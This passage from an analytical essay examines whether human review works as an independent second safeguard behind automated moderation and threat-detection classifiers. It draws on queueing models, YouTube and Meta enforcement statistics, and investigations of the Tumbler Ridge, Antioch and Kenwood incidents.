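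The model divides time into short periods, with at most one post arriving in each. The software can detect a post's type, such as whether it contains a sensitive word, but not how harmful the post itself is. It decides whether to keep the post up for now, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post a person should review next. Reviewers always discover how harmful a post is and correct any mistake. Until they do, a harmful post left up causes harm in every period, and a harmless post taken down counts as a loss in every period.

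The trade-off is between the mistake that a review might correct and the delay that it causes for other posts. If the software knows how harm varies within each type, the algorithm adds a post to the queue when

β × r × L ≥ Q.

Here r is the average loss per period if the software makes its best guess about a post of that type and no person checks it, and L is the number of periods people will keep viewing the post. Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight β determines how long the queue may grow. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly people can review each type.

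In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, posts of type A are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, so r is 0.5, and they last 10,000 periods. Posts of type B are harmful 95% of the time and last 1,000 periods. The software's best guess is to remove them, so r is only 0.05. With β at about 0.007, under the rule the algorithm accepts another A while up to 35 are waiting, but accepts a B only when no other B is waiting.

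The usual practice of reviewing borderline cases would also favour type A here, but the two approaches can lead to different choices. Two types of post may have the same average harm, but the harm may vary much more from post to post in one of them. Reviewers' time is better spent on that type, because the software's estimate is more often wrong there.

Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with a benchmark that has the same limited number of reviewers but no delay in reviewing the posts sent to them. They call the extra loss per period "regret". If the service relies only on software, or sends every post to people, regret can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays in circulation. Under their algorithm, regret grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts last four times as long, the upper limit on regret doubles. They prove that no fixed rule can improve on this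 square-root growth.

They also simulated a service whose review capacity repeatedly fell from 9 units to 2. The algorithm's regret stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, even though one of them was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period. So a service with good staffing data still needs to check how many items are waiting.

Another of their simulations is more worrying for anyone who wants two barriers. This time the software had to learn how harmful each type of post was from reviewers' decisions. A simple version of the algorithm used optimistic estimates of how useful a review would be, which is a standard way to encourage exploration. But the queue of type A posts was always longer than the queue of type B posts, so reviewers never reviewed a type B post. The software therefore never learned that 95% of type B posts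 were harmful, and kept leaving them up.

Congestion in one category had caused both safeguards to fail in another. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a separate queue for posts whose labels would help the software learn. It holds at most one post at a time, which is reviewed before everything else. With this queue, the software in the simulation learned early that type B was harmful. A service could adapt the idea by reserving a little review time for kinds of content that reviewers have rarely seen, even when its main queue is overloaded.

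The evidence for the algorithm consists of proofs and simulations, and some of the assumptions are generous: that reviewers never make mistakes, that how long each post will stay in circulation is known in advance, and that the harmfulness of each type of post doesn't change over time. The last assumption is doubtful when people invent new code words to avoid detection.

The algorithm doesn't make human review more independent, even if it works well. When many similar posts are waiting, the software doesn't add another to the queue, and that post keeps the classification the software gave it. This may reduce total harm, but it makes the chance that a person checks a post depend on what other people posted that day. After an incident, an investigator would need to know how long the queue was when the post arrived.

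*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a related problem in which software reliability drifts over time. One response is to lower the threshold during the drift and let the queue hold the extra cases until people can examine them. But beyond a certain combination of drift and arrivals, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. A classifier that gets worse needs more human checking, so a service that staffs its review team for normal days may run out of reviewers because the classifier has failed.

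### When platforms lost their reviewers

In March 2020, the pandemic forced platforms to send many reviewers home. This was the opposite kind of overload, in which review capacity fell while posts kept arriving. YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review and accepted that the software would remove more harmless ones. The table compares figures that YouTube and Facebook published for the first two quarters of that year.

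| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook actions on suicide and self-injury content | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram actions on suicide and self-injury content | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Instagram actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1 million | 479,000 |

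YouTube reinstated about 25% of appealed videos in the first quarter and 49% in the second. The barrier against wrongful enforcement had weakened, and YouTube had to correct many more mistakes after removing the videos. Most people didn't appeal, so the figures don't show how many mistakes went uncorrected.

Enforcement on Facebook and Instagram fell in areas that relied heavily on people. Meta's Rosen attributed the declines in the table to having fewer reviewers. Over the same period, Facebook's actions against hate speech, which relied more on software, rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million.

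The drop in enforcement of nearly 80% on Instagram in a single quarter fits the one-barrier view well. Where software could not make the final decision, losing the reviewers removed much of the protection against missed harm. Other changes may have affected the figures, because people used social media differently during lockdowns and the companies were changing their software at the same time. There could also have been less harmful content to find, though it is hard to explain such a large and sudden drop that way.

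The companies have since cut some review work by choice. More than 2,000 moderators at a contractor in Barcelona lost their jobs in 2025 after Meta ended its contract there. TikTok told several hundred staff in Britain that their moderation jobs were at risk as it moved work elsewhere and used more AI.

Having fewer reviewers doesn't necessarily lengthen queues, because a service can raise its threshold or stop looking for less serious violations, as Meta has done. The backlog then shrinks because fewer items enter it, but some of the items kept out are harmful. If the service in the running example went back to flagging 10,000 items by dropping the 1,500 lowest-scoring flags and another 500, its reviewers would have time to spare again. But the 20 harmful items among those 1,500 would now be missed by the classifier, rather than flagged and left unreviewed. An operator that reported only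 its average waiting time would appear to have solved the problem.

### When a decision comes too late

A late decision can still limit how many people see a post, but it may do nothing to prevent a planned attack. OpenAI has set up a direct contact channel with the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. That could speed up referrals, but a conversation still has to reach a reviewer first.

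The earlier formula for the chance that review fails after a classifier miss needs one more term. Let t be the chance that the reviewer decides early enough to prevent the harm, once the item is in the queue. If t doesn't depend on whether the reviewer judges the item correctly, the chance that review fails is

1 − v × t × (1 − r).

In the extended example, v was 0.5 and r was 0.1, so review failed on 55% of the classifier's misses. If only 80% of review decisions come in time, review fails on 64%.

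For a conversation that the classifier flagged, v is 1. Suppose 100 flagged conversations each contain a threat to attack on a specific date, and reviewers recognise 90% of the threats they read. If they open only 60 of the conversations before the dates arrive, they recognise 54 threats in time. Retraining the reviewers to be perfect would raise that to 60. Shortening the queue so that the same reviewers could open 90 conversations in time would raise it to 81, so the operator would gain far more from reducing the delay.

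Prompt review doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a threat. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting about eight months before the attack but did not refer her to the police. A short queue would not have changed the decision not to refer her.

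To estimate t, an operator needs to record when the classifier flagged each item, when a reviewer first opened it and when someone acted. A typical waiting time isn't enough, because a queue with a median wait of ten minutes can leave one item in 20 waiting for a month. If the service ranks the queue by score, the items that wait longest will tend to be those the classifier rated least likely to be harmful.

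## How to count the two after an incident

Across a whole service, v, t and r are rates that an operator has to estimate from many items. For a single item in a past incident, an investigator with good records can look up whether a person saw the item and, if so, whether that person was in time and whether they were right. The investigator can then work out which safeguards existed and which ones the incident tested.

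### Five questions for each path to harm

The investigator has to begin by saying what the harm was, because human review can be a barrier against wrongful enforcement without being one against missed harm. A path to harm is one sequence of steps that led to it or could have done. If someone makes the same threat from two accounts, each account is a separate path. For each path, the investigator asks:

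1. Did a person see the item?
2. Which route brought it to them: a flag, a user report, a random sample or an outside referral?
3. What score or label did they see with it?
4. Did they see it early enough to prevent the harm?
5. Could they stop the harm themselves, or did somebody else have to act on their decision?

The answers place the human part of each path in one of four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Where the fault may lie |
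|---|---|---|
| Never called on | The item never entered a queue for people | Threshold, reporting tools, software that closes reports |
| Called on too late | The item entered a queue, but nobody decided before the harm | Staffing, ranking of the queue |
| Called on and wrong | A reviewer decided in time but misjudged the item | Training, policy, missing context, influence of the score |
| Correct but not acted on | A reviewer judged the item correctly in time, but the harm went ahead | Authority, escalation, communication |

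An item still unopened in the queue when the harm occurs belongs in the second category. No individual reviewer faced a demand, but the software had flagged the item for review and the delay kept that review from happening in time. If a reviewer opened the item late and also misjudged it, the investigator should record both failures, since a shorter queue alone would not have helped.

In the extended example, where users reported 100 of the classifier's misses, 190 harmful items got through. Reviewers were never asked about 100 of these (the first category) and misjudged the other 90 (the third). When software closed reports about very low-scoring items, the total rose to 244, with 160 in the first category and 84 in the third. An operator that tracked only its reviewers' mistakes would have seen a small improvement, from 90 to 84.

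To decide whether human review was a second barrier against missed harm, the investigator can ask whether a person could still have seen the item in time and stopped the harm if the classifier had scored it zero. If so, there were two barriers, and the categories help to explain why the second one failed. If not, the classifier was the only barrier. A review route that exists only in a policy document shouldn't count, so the investigator should look for similar items that reached a reviewer that way.

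For wrongful enforcement, the investigator instead asks whether a reviewer who recognised the mistake could have stopped the penalty on every path that led to it.

### Records to keep

Answering these questions takes more than a log of final decisions. An operator would need to record:

- every occasion on which a person opened the item, and for how long
- how the item entered the queue, including any user reports that software closed
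- the score, the threshold and the classifier version at the time, and what the reviewer's screen displayed
- when the user posted the item, and when software flagged it, a person opened it, a person decided and somebody acted
- every recommendation, including those a manager overruled, with the reason
- the wording of the policy on that day

Running today's classifier on an old item may not reproduce the original score, because engineers may have retrained the classifier since, possibly on that item. Operators have little everyday use for the scores of unflagged items, but an investigator needs them after a miss. Storing a score and a few timestamps also reveals much less about a user than storing the conversation would.

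If a record is missing, investigators should enter "unknown". They may be tempted to fill the gap with reviewer error because they can interview the reviewers.

### Re-review without the score

Suppose the records show that a reviewer released a harmful post that a user had reported, while the screen displayed the classifier's score of 0.04. The post might have been hard for anyone to judge, or the low score might have swayed the reviewer toward releasing it. Nobody can rerun the original decision, but the operator can estimate what a reviewer who hadn't seen the score would have decided.

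It could send the post to 40 reviewers who don't know the case and randomly choose 20 of them to see the score. All 40 should get the policy and context that the original reviewer had. The post should arrive as a user report among their ordinary work, so that nothing marks it as the cause of an incident.

If 3 of the 20 reviewers without the score release the post, and 9 of the 20 with it do, then a reviewer would miss this post about 15% of the time without the score and 45% with it. Assuming that seeing the score never helps anyone catch this post, it accounts for 30 of those 45 percentage points, or two-thirds of the misses by reviewers who see it. The operator still can't tell whether the score caused the original reviewer's mistake.

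With 20 people in each group, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points, so re-reviewing one item proves little. Re-reviewing ten such items would cut the margin to around 8 points, though it would be somewhat larger if the same people judged several of them.

Re-review is less useful for a notorious case, because reviewers will recognise it and know how it ended. If an item never reached a reviewer, human review still doesn't count as a barrier for that item, and re-review can estimate only how much a working route to a person would have helped.

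### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a secondary school, then herself. She had used two ChatGPT accounts. The evidence about what OpenAI did comes from the company, journalists citing unnamed sources, and people suing the company.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the first account in June 2025 and that people had then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. The police have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shootings, according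 to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case and that some urged leaders to alert the police.

According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs go further and allege that the investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended a referral, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the decision, and denied that politics or public relations played a role. These denials do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.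 British Columbia also alleges in its own lawsuit that OpenAI failed to follow its reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

| Question | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person see it? | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not publicly known |
| By which route? | Automated detection | Not publicly known |
| With what score or label? | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
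| In time? | Yes, about eight months before the attack | OpenAI identified the account only after the attack |
| With power to stop the harm? | OpenAI could ban the user or alert the police | The same, if anyone had reviewed it |
| Category | Called on and wrong, or correct but not acted on | Unknown, possibly never called on |

The category for the first account depends on the disputed facts. In the company's version, people reviewed the case in time and decided against a referral, which fits "called on and wrong". The mistake may have been in the rule rather than in anyone's judgement, because O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. If the investigators recommended a referral and someone overruled them, the case moves to "correct but not acted on", and training reviewers would not address the failure.

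Using either category assumes that a referral would have been the right decision, but doesn't imply that it would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew the attacker. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. If we follow Dowell's advice on where a protection layer ends, the layer here runs from the software through the reviewers and OpenAI's leaders to the police, and any of them could have failed.

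The classifier flagged the first account, so this was not a case where a miss left reviewers with nothing to see. Even so, there seems to have been only one barrier. If the classifier had scored the account's conversations near zero, a person would probably have seen them only through a chance check or an outside tip. Other users can report a public post, but nobody else normally sees a private conversation with a chatbot.

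Less is known about the second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the attacker kept discussing violence on it until the day of the attack, and that OpenAI has not explained why it missed the account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return and classifiers that flag violent conversations, either of which could have brought the account to a reviewer.

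If neither did, no reviewer was asked to look. A conversation could also have waited unopened in a queue, or a reviewer could have dismissed it without knowing that OpenAI had banned the same person before. OpenAI's statement that it found the account later fits all three, since it may mean only that nobody had connected the account with the attacker. The company's logs should show which happened.

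The two detection systems might not have been two barriers against the attack. If both sent cases to the same reviewers under the same referral criteria, a second flag might only have led to a second ban. OpenAI has promised to improve its detection of returning users and to periodically reassess the thresholds for detecting violent activity. Those changes could help with the second account. The more relevant change for the first account, which OpenAI's software did detect, is to the referral criteria.

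### Antioch High School

Omnilert sells software that searches school security camera footage for guns and alerts staff when it detects one. In 2025, two schools that used it had opposite kinds of incidents.

On 22 January, a 17-year-old student entered the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville and fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Maury County Source's *New Details Emerge One Year After Antioch High School Shooting*. He killed one student, and another suffered a graze wound. The software raised no alert about his gun.

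The school district told CNN that the shooter's weapon had not activated the system because of where he was relative to the cameras. Omnilert denied that the software had malfunctioned, saying the gun was not visible to the cameras. The two explanations differ slightly. WPLN News reported that the district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while the company said its camera was not pointing at the shooting. A sharper camera or better software might have helped if he was in view but too far away, but not if no camera covered that part of the room. Gizmodo reported that the software did detect the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards, which suggests that it was running.

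Under either explanation, the human reviewers received nothing to review. Whether the software failed depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. A program that never receives an image of a gun hasn't misclassified one. But the school was relying on a barrier made up of cameras, software, reviewers and responders, and that barrier faced a demand when an armed student walked in. The barrier failed to detect him, even if Omnilert is right that its software did not malfunction.

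Even a perfect alert in the cafeteria might have come too late to prevent the shots. At the second school, reviewers needed one to two minutes to judge an image, several times longer than the shooting lasted. An alert could have prevented the shooting only if the gun had appeared on camera earlier, perhaps in a corridor. An alert in the cafeteria might still have brought help sooner, so it would have served mainly as a mitigation barrier.

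### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had only a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives an official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
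| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The harm in this case was wrongful enforcement, so the software's false alarm was the threat and human review was the barrier. The barrier worked on the path that the school system had designed. Trained staff judged the image correctly within two minutes, and nobody who reviewed it called the police.

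But the alert had also gone straight to other people. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General noted that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and talking to the police.

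The reviewers' decision therefore belongs under "correct but not acted on". It was available for 11 minutes before the principal's report and for 17 before the police arrived, but it couldn't affect the actions of anyone who hadn't noticed it. The principal also judged the alert, and got it wrong. But under the school system's rules, the principal was to receive alerts only for information, so the principal's judgment bypassed the barrier and doesn't count as a second one.

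The school system responded with reminders and retraining, which are degradation controls. It is hard to know what they build on, because the Inspector General could not confirm the original in-person training without attendance logs. The Inspector General also recommended that everyone view alerts in Omnilert's app and that the safety office review how many people receive them. Sending alerts to other staff only after the reviewers had decided would have prevented the sequence of events that led to the drawn guns.

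That change has a drawback, because a principal who receives alerts directly can still call the police if the reviewers wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. Direct alerts therefore make the system somewhat less likely to miss a gun but more likely to send police to a false alarm. Suppose the software produces 3,000 false alarms, reviewers wrongly pass on 1% of them, and principals wrongly report 1% of the ones that reviewers cancel. The police would respond to about 60 false alarms instead of 30. A school system might accept that for a second chance to catch a real gun, but it should understand the tradeoff when it decides.

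### Why incidents can't reveal dependence

Neither school case involved a trained reviewer who misjudged an image, but that does not show such errors are rare. Investigators learn of incidents because the safeguards failed, so incidents are a biased sample of the occasions on which the safeguards had to work.

The table compares two services with the same average miss rates. The first is the small service from the earlier example, where reviewers see everything and either the classifier or a reviewer can stop an item. In the second, the classifier and the reviewers fail independently of each other. The figures are rounded and are for 1,000 harmful items.

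| | Independent failures | Dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 17 | 50 |
| Classifier misses, reviewer catches | 163 | 130 |
| Classifier catches, reviewer misses | 78 | 46 |
| Both catch | 742 | 774 |

Only the items in the first row become incidents. An investigator who studied 17 from each service would find that both safeguards had failed in all 34, and could not tell which service's safeguards were dependent. The investigator also needs the second row to see the difference. Reviewers at the first service miss 17 of the 180 items that the classifier missed, or 9.5%, while those at the second miss 27.5%.

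The second row consists of near misses, where one safeguard failed and the other prevented the harm. Operators already have records of some, such as a post with a low score that a reviewer removed after a user report, though they may not call them near misses. For wrongful enforcement, the equivalent is a false alarm that a reviewer cancelled. Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which required calling the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Not all the others were mistakes about harmless objects, since the software also detects guns that police officers carry. The school system could check how often someone reported an alert to the police after reviewers had cancelled it. If this happened only at Kenwood, the direct alerts rarely caused the problem. If staff reported many cancelled alerts and the police arrived after the students had left,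 the direct alerts caused it often.

Successes are harder to recognise when the harm is an attack. OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint, which was summarising a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. One case involved a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. If no attack follows a referral, the referral may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one.

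OpenAI may soon have better data. CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) quotes a statement from Canada's AI minister that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to apply the new referral standards to previously flagged cases. Counting the old cases that would now qualify, most of which were presumably not followed by an attack, would be more informative about the referral rule than studying the one well-known case more closely.

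### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had read how a little-known historical conflict ended rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

An investigator who reads a conversation after an attack is in a similar position. Suppose a service flags 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five of their users will later attack someone. One warning sign appears in four of those five accounts and in 200 of the others. Anyone who reads only the attackers' files will find the sign in 80% of them and may wonder how the reviewers could have ignored it. But the reviewers saw it in 204 accounts, 98% of which belonged to people who would never attack anyone.

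This is a reason to judge the decision about Tumbler Ridge carefully, but not to excuse it. Mint describes another case from the same Wall Street Journal report, in which OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police about a teenager in Texas who had used ChatGPT to role-play a school shooting. The staff who spoke to the newspaper knew of no violence by him since. If OpenAI had similar evidence when it made the two decisions, an investigator should judge them equally good or bad.

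OpenAI's revised criteria are less open to this objection than a rule written entirely after the attack. O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that the work with outside experts had taken place several months earlier. But OpenAI already knew what the user had done when it concluded that this account would meet the new criteria. If the criteria changed before February, rechecking old cases against them might have brought the first account back to a reviewer in time. Altman's promise in March suggests that such checks were not routine.

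Blind re-review can reduce hindsight bias as well as the influence of the score. The operator hides the outcome, mixes the case with similar ones where no incident followed, and asks reviewers to apply the policy in force at the original decision. If most reviewers also decline to refer the case, the fault probably lies in the policy. A second group can apply the new policy to the same cases to show how many more people the operator would refer to the police under it.

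### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks counting barriers is the wrong way to understand accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she criticises models that explain an accident as a chain of events, each of which a barrier might have interrupted. Her criticism challenges everything above, including the bow tie.

She argues that serious accidents can happen when every component works as intended, because the harm comes from how the components interact. Kenwood fits this description well. School officials said that the software had worked as intended. The reviewers cancelled the alert, the school's officer followed up a report of a weapon, and the police responded to it. The principal departed from the protocol, but the design of the messages made that easy. Investigators looking for the failed barrier could blame the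 principal and miss a system that sent an alarm to 15 people and relied on all of them to notice the cancellation.

Leveson also objects that an analyst chooses where a chain of events begins and ends. For Tumbler Ridge, the chain could start with the first flag, the chatbot's design or the attacker's access to guns, and each choice makes different people responsible.

Leveson's objection to assuming independence bears most directly on the count. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber and the flare tower were all out of service or inadequate. Leveson argues that the same management decisions and pressure to cut costs had weakened all three, so their joint failure was not the extraordinary coincidence it would seem to an analyst who treated them as independent. A content platform that cuts its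 budget could similarly lose reviewers, classifier maintenance and the team that handles user reports in the same quarter. An investigator who checked only whether a low score could block a user report might overlook the shared budget and call the two routes independent.

She proposes treating safety as a control problem. Managers, operators and software each have to keep some process within safe limits, which requires accurate feedback about its state. Investigators then ask why the controls were inadequate and why the people involved thought they were adequate. This approach can describe feedback loops that a bow-tie diagram can't easily show, such as a classifier that learns from reviewers' decisions, or an operator that lowers its threshold because it trusts its reviewers.

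Much of this is right, and it limits what a count can do. Sorting Kenwood under "correct but not acted on" identifies where the protection broke down but doesn't explain why the school system sent out alerts as it did. A count also can't explain how OpenAI chose its original criteria for a referral. An investigation therefore needs to continue after the barriers have been counted.

However, operators who describe a classifier and human review as two safeguards are claiming that one can still work when the other fails. An investigator can check that claim by counting the safeguards, without believing that accidents are chains of events. If a low score would have kept every reviewer from seeing the item, the claim is false for that item, whatever else was wrong with the organisation. Analysing the controls would probably uncover the same problem, but it takes longer and doesn't by itself produce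 a failure rate that an operator can compare from year to year.

The five questions also draw partly on Leveson's approach, since they trace information from one person to another instead of only identifying which part broke. Her Bhopal example suggests a sixth question for an investigator who finds two barriers: could one management decision have weakened both? At Buncefield, one such decision could have weakened both the gauge and the switch.
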